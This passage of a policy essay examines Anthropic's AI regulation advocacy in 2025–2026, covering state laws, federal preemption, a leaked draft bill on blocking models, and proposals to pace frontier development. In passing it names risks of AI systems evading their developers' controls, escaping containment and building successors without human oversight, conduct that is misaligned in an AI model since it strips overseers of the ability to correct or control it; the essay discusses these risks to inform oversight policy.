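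Much of this resembles the risk reports and outside reviews in version 3.0 of the RSP. The Massachusetts proposal would extend the outside review to every large developer and make it regular. Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* that OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts amendment. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI wanted other states to follow Illinois and warned that the reviews would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. However, the amendment does not make developers wait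 for an evaluation before releasing a model, and Ryan notes that the state could not use the findings to halt development. Any delay would come from the work of supporting the evaluators, which could be considerable when they return every four months, especially in the first years, when few organisations will be qualified.

The proposal may well fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. The Senate put it in an economic development bill, but the House passed a version of that bill without rules on frontier AI. Negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. According to Mendelsohn, the bill will lapse if they do not agree by January 5, 2027.

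### The complaint that SB 53 was too weak

Some safety advocates think SB 53 was watered down and that Anthropic should not have settled for it. Amodei replied in a December 2026 post on X, translated by 凤凰网, that Anthropic had earlier produced a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill. He wrote that Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. Amodei considered the result the strongest bill that could pass, and said Anthropic had made clear at the time that it was only a start.

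The committee's records support part of this account. Amendments removed the audits and cut the maximum fine by 90% while the bill was in the Legislature, and Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. The records do not show which company insisted on which change, or how much stricter a bill Wiener could have passed. In its endorsement, Anthropic also asked for more detailed disclosure, which fits the claim that it wanted a stronger law, but it did not ask legislators to restore the audits.

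SB 53 has a mixed record as a first step. A weak law can be a foundation for stronger ones, but it also gives their opponents a respectable alternative to support. Amodei credits SB 53's passage with allowing Anthropic to advance stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and he says the company played a key role in Illinois. Illinois did build on California's text and add to it. In New York, the Legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, before California acted, but the governor later cut it down, using SB 53 as the model.

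### Federal attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This moratorium would have made SB 53 close to useless. Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times* in June, arguing that ten years was far too long for a technology changing this quickly, and that the moratorium would take away states' power to act while Congress had nothing to put in its place. He proposed a national transparency standard instead, and accepted that it could override state laws. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

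Anthropic published its proposed standard that month. According to Anthropic's later summary, the standard would require the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing serious risks, and a "system card" describing the tests and safeguards for each model they released. It would also make it illegal to lie about compliance or to punish employees who raised concerns about violations. The requirements would be light and would change as best practices emerged. California enacted a very similar law within three months. That law also requires incident reporting, which is not among the main points in Anthropic's summary.

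In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, and by March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt them. Cooley advised companies that the California and New York laws would stay in force until Congress or the courts acted. Illinois then passed SB 315 despite what Levi and colleagues call strong opposition from the administration.

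The dispute also moved into election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, set out to elect candidates who opposed state regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei describes this spending, and the company's repeated fights against preemption, as mostly defensive. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, found that staff had also given their own money to candidates and committees in the state while lawmakers there were considering the safety rules.

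### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the company's own interests. He blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

The mechanism he had in mind is familiar in economics. Complying with a rule often costs a large company and a small one about the same amount. The large company can spread the cost over billions of dollars of sales, while the small one may have to give up or never start. An established company can therefore profit from a rule that also burdens it, and warnings about catastrophe would help get the rule passed.

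Amodei replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic sells to many start-ups and has no reason to harm them. The statute largely supports this. A start-up building a product on someone else's model has no duties under the act unless it does an enormous amount of further training. A start-up that trains its own frontier model, which is already very expensive, must publish a basic report, report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect whistleblower protections. It does not need a framework and cannot be fined under the act.

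Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, reports that start-ups dispute that revenue thresholds free them from higher compliance burdens, and warns that costly rules or vague safety standards can favour established companies. A growing company might also dislike the prospect of crossing SB 53's revenue threshold. But the law mostly requires documents that several leading companies were already publishing, so those costs seem unlikely to determine whether a company with $500 million in revenue survives.

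A more plausible version of the charge is that such laws give Anthropic an advantage over its large rivals. Anthropic already had a safety policy, published detailed reports on its models and employed people to write them, so a law based on those practices would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that had neglected them. The revenue threshold doesn't exempt these rivals, because they are above it. The advantage is probably small under SB 53 but could matter more in Massachusetts, where the evaluations would take far more work and Anthropic already has practice with outside reviewers.

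That advantage would exist even if Anthropic's motives were sincere, since any company that adopts a precaution early gains when the law requires it of everyone. The better test is whether the precaution reduces risk enough to justify requiring it. Amodei has said that he read public choice economics, which studies such self-interest in politics, while working on SB 1047. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics' attempts to apply the idea to AI regulation make almost no sense. He is too dismissive of the effect on rivals, though his position on start-ups is well supported. He also believes that Anthropic's push for state laws is part of the reason some government departments have treated it with hostility. If he is right, the company has done itself considerable harm by supporting a law that carries only million-dollar fines.

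## The 2026 proposals for federal testing, model blocking and preemption

In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if companies design or operate them badly. He wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration for AI, with mandatory tests and government power to stop or reverse a release. President Trump had already signed an executive order on AI, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei thought it should go further and make testing compulsory. Amodei added that the most powerful systems might eventually need stricter treatment, more like nuclear material than aircraft.

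### The Advanced AI Framework

Alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) released its Advanced AI Framework, a legislative proposal written mainly for Congress. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, but the financial test limits coverage to a few companies. 陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, counts five: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

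These companies would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to publish a safety framework, a risk report every six months, and a system card for each major release. They would also have to protect their model weights from outsiders and insiders, regularly try to break into their own systems, and report serious incidents within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, which would close a gap in SB 53.

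Within six months of the law's passage, each company would also have to engage an independent evaluator and give it access to the most capable models and the unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish its own view of the risks and say where it disagreed with the company. Anthropic recognised that companies might seek out the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government could license and rate evaluators, assign them at random in high-stakes cases, or arrange a common fund to pay them.

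Anthropic was less definite about model blocking and offered lawmakers a range of options. A government agency could act if a company skipped a required report, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time and access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, forbid new releases until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for each remedy. Anthropic suggested that in emergencies a remedy could take effect immediately and lapse if a court did not uphold it.

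Anthropic had barely discussed preemption in 2024. In the framework, it argued that Congress should preempt state law only if it passed a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Even then, Congress should override only state rules on the specific functions the federal regime had taken over, such as catastrophic-risk testing. Anthropic also proposed that courts resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour, and that complying with federal law should not shield a company from state lawsuits.

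### The draft bill

Some congressional offices asked to see the framework as legislation, and Anthropic's staff wrote a draft. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the framework's proposals. The 37-page text was unfinished, with an empty findings section and penalties that were in brackets or blank, according to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026).

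The procedure for blocking a model was more developed. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each large developer and its models every 180 days. The developer could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. If an evaluator concluded, for example, that a new model was about to enable a biological attack, it would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. To stop the model, Commerce would have to ask the federal district court in Washington, which could suspend it for an initial 45 days.

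The court could do this only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. 陈 reports that no other federal agency could halt a frontier model on its own, and that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the threshold.

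The word "imminent" could defeat much of the purpose of testing before release. A test may show that a model gives a novice dangerous help with a weapon, but Commerce would struggle to prove that an attack was imminent because no attacker would have the unreleased model yet.

The draft would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation. That covers the core of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would have kept their laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and how businesses use AI.

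### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Congress already had such a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. It would set uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that vary by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state laws on AI model development for three years, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. In *Congress Should Do Something*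 (2026), he argued for fixing it.

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) found Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He points out that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act provided for standards or licences. Both texts would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim did prefer Anthropic's provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research.

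### The objections and Anthropic's replies

Bullock warned that, without official standards, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic had described almost the same danger in June, and the draft left out the licences Anthropic had suggested as a remedy.

The draft's rules would also have been hard to update. Hashim notes that Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so with state laws overridden, only Congress could have strengthened the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's insistence since 2024 that AI rules must be easy to update. The June framework had suggested that an agency could keep the details current.

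The angriest dispute was over model blocking. Under the draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use. Because the draft also restricted state courts, he thought it would probably make a frontier model harder to block than under existing law.

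Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. He compared the procedure to the way courts handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards, and agreed that the bar must not be "so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, rejected the comparison, arguing that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. In his view, the government already does this informally, as it did with Claude Fable 5, and a formal procedure would be better.

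Amodei gave a different defence in his December post on X, which 凤凰网 translated. He argued that an agency with unlimited power to block models never has to develop a disciplined process and may approve models more casually. An agency that must justify its decisions, for example to a court, tends to be more rigorous, so a law that sounds lenient can be strict in practice.

This is a good argument for making an agency give reasons and face judicial review, though Amodei cited no examples. It is a much weaker argument for the draft. An agency that blocks a model first and defends the order in court a week later also has to give reasons and face review, and Anthropic's framework had included that option for emergencies. The argument also gives no reason to require that the risk be imminent, or to have the court weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from failing to block it.

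Cimino also defended the harm thresholds as copied from California law, but said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. The numbers do come from SB 53, where they help define the risks that a company must assess and describe. Anthropic's draft instead used them to limit when the federal government could act, and it changed California's "material" risk to an imminent one.

Anthropic largely conceded on preemption. Cimino said that the company wanted only narrow, "scalpel-like" preemption in exchange for a stronger national policy, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing a bill that did not constrain state or federal regulation. He promised to revise the text to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company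 was by then "on the defensive".

In December Amodei admitted that the preemption language was too broad and that he had not read the draft. He said it was a quick attempt to put the framework into legislative language, not a serious campaign to pass a bill. In a serious campaign he would have read every word twice, as he had with SB 1047. He also thought his staff should not have made the draft look like a complete bill, and he took responsibility for the mistakes. His account makes it more likely that the broad preemption was careless rather than a secret change of policy. But the draft is hard to reconcile with his claim in the same post that Anthropic advocates exactly the same things everywhere, because congressional offices had received a text that would have overridden state laws without meeting the framework's own condition for doing so.

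A hostile administration had singled Anthropic out, and Hashim suspects the company wrote the draft to protect itself from government power. This simpler motive would explain the many limits on blocking models, and Amodei's explanation doesn't rule it out.

### Pacing the frontier

In September, while his staff worked on the draft, Amodei publicly asked for more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed three steps. Companies would host outside evaluators with employee-level access, democratic governments and industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally and has since begun working with such evaluators. The White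 House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI chief executives signed, later encouraged similar steps across the industry. The White House has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Amodei had compared the evaluators to bank supervisors. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of tech executives' manifestos, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can punish banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering.

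In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei partly answers the point about punishment. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". One careless company could endanger the public even if all the others were careful. He therefore set out five principles for legislation, most of which Anthropic had begun to follow voluntarily in some form.

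| Proposed legal duty | Anthropic's voluntary practice |
|---|---|
| Assess the risks whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally | Risk reports every three to six months under the RSP |
| Submit models to testing by the government or licensed outsiders; the government can block release, internal use or training | Outside review of risk reports in some cases |
| Give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee | Work with embedded evaluators has begun |
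| Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future models; an agency can extend the wait | A 14-day wait, as an experiment |
| Slow the industry by blocking models whose abilities outrun their safety and security | Training of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, to January |

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. It would give people time to study each new model before it helped build the next one. Amodei did not want to ban AI companies from using models to write code and filter data, which they already do.

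For the last principle, Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies could use for research. He now prefers capability thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh also points out that an agency with these powers could stop a company from training a model even when no disaster was imminent, which he calls close to "a license to train".

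These principles differ from the leaked draft on most of the disputed points. The government could act against an "unacceptable" risk, government agencies or licensed evaluators would do the testing, and the blocking power would extend to training. Amodei still wanted a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, but did not insist that a court approve each block in advance. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. The backlash may have hastened this shift, but Amodei says his policy team was already working on the pacing ideas when the draft leaked.

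### Would the waiting period buy enough time?

Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, but the waiting period would probably add much less time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported a median delay of about two weeks for Anthropic's 14-day version if developers kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

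Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate models, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. Still, the wait would have to be several times longer, or be combined with other limits, to gain the time Amodei wants.

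Lifland supported the proposals on risk assessment, testing and embedded evaluators, and thought the waiting period was promising. But he wanted limits on the computing power used for AI research, and he thought the United States should pause that research while seeking a deal with China. Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that export controls, better security and measures against copying American models would preserve enough of a lead to allow some caution.

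### The bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet federal safety standards. It would also let a federal AI centre limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Its emergency powers would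 begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months.

Amodei wrote in December that Anthropic would support bills or seek changes to them depending on how well they fit his five principles. He did not say which it would do for any of these three bills. The bills he asked for by name in November, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, aimed to restrict China's access to chips.

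Judged on the proposals' main terms, the SAFE AI Act fits Amodei's principles best because it combines embedded evaluators, a blocking power and limits on the pace of development. It could still test his commitment to those principles. The centre could restrict the inputs to AI development, which might include capping computing power, an approach he likes less. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Amodei may find this too strict, because he wants liability to depend on whether the company took reasonable care.

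Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which improves the chances of a vote. The president could still veto a bill, and Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the administration to do so.
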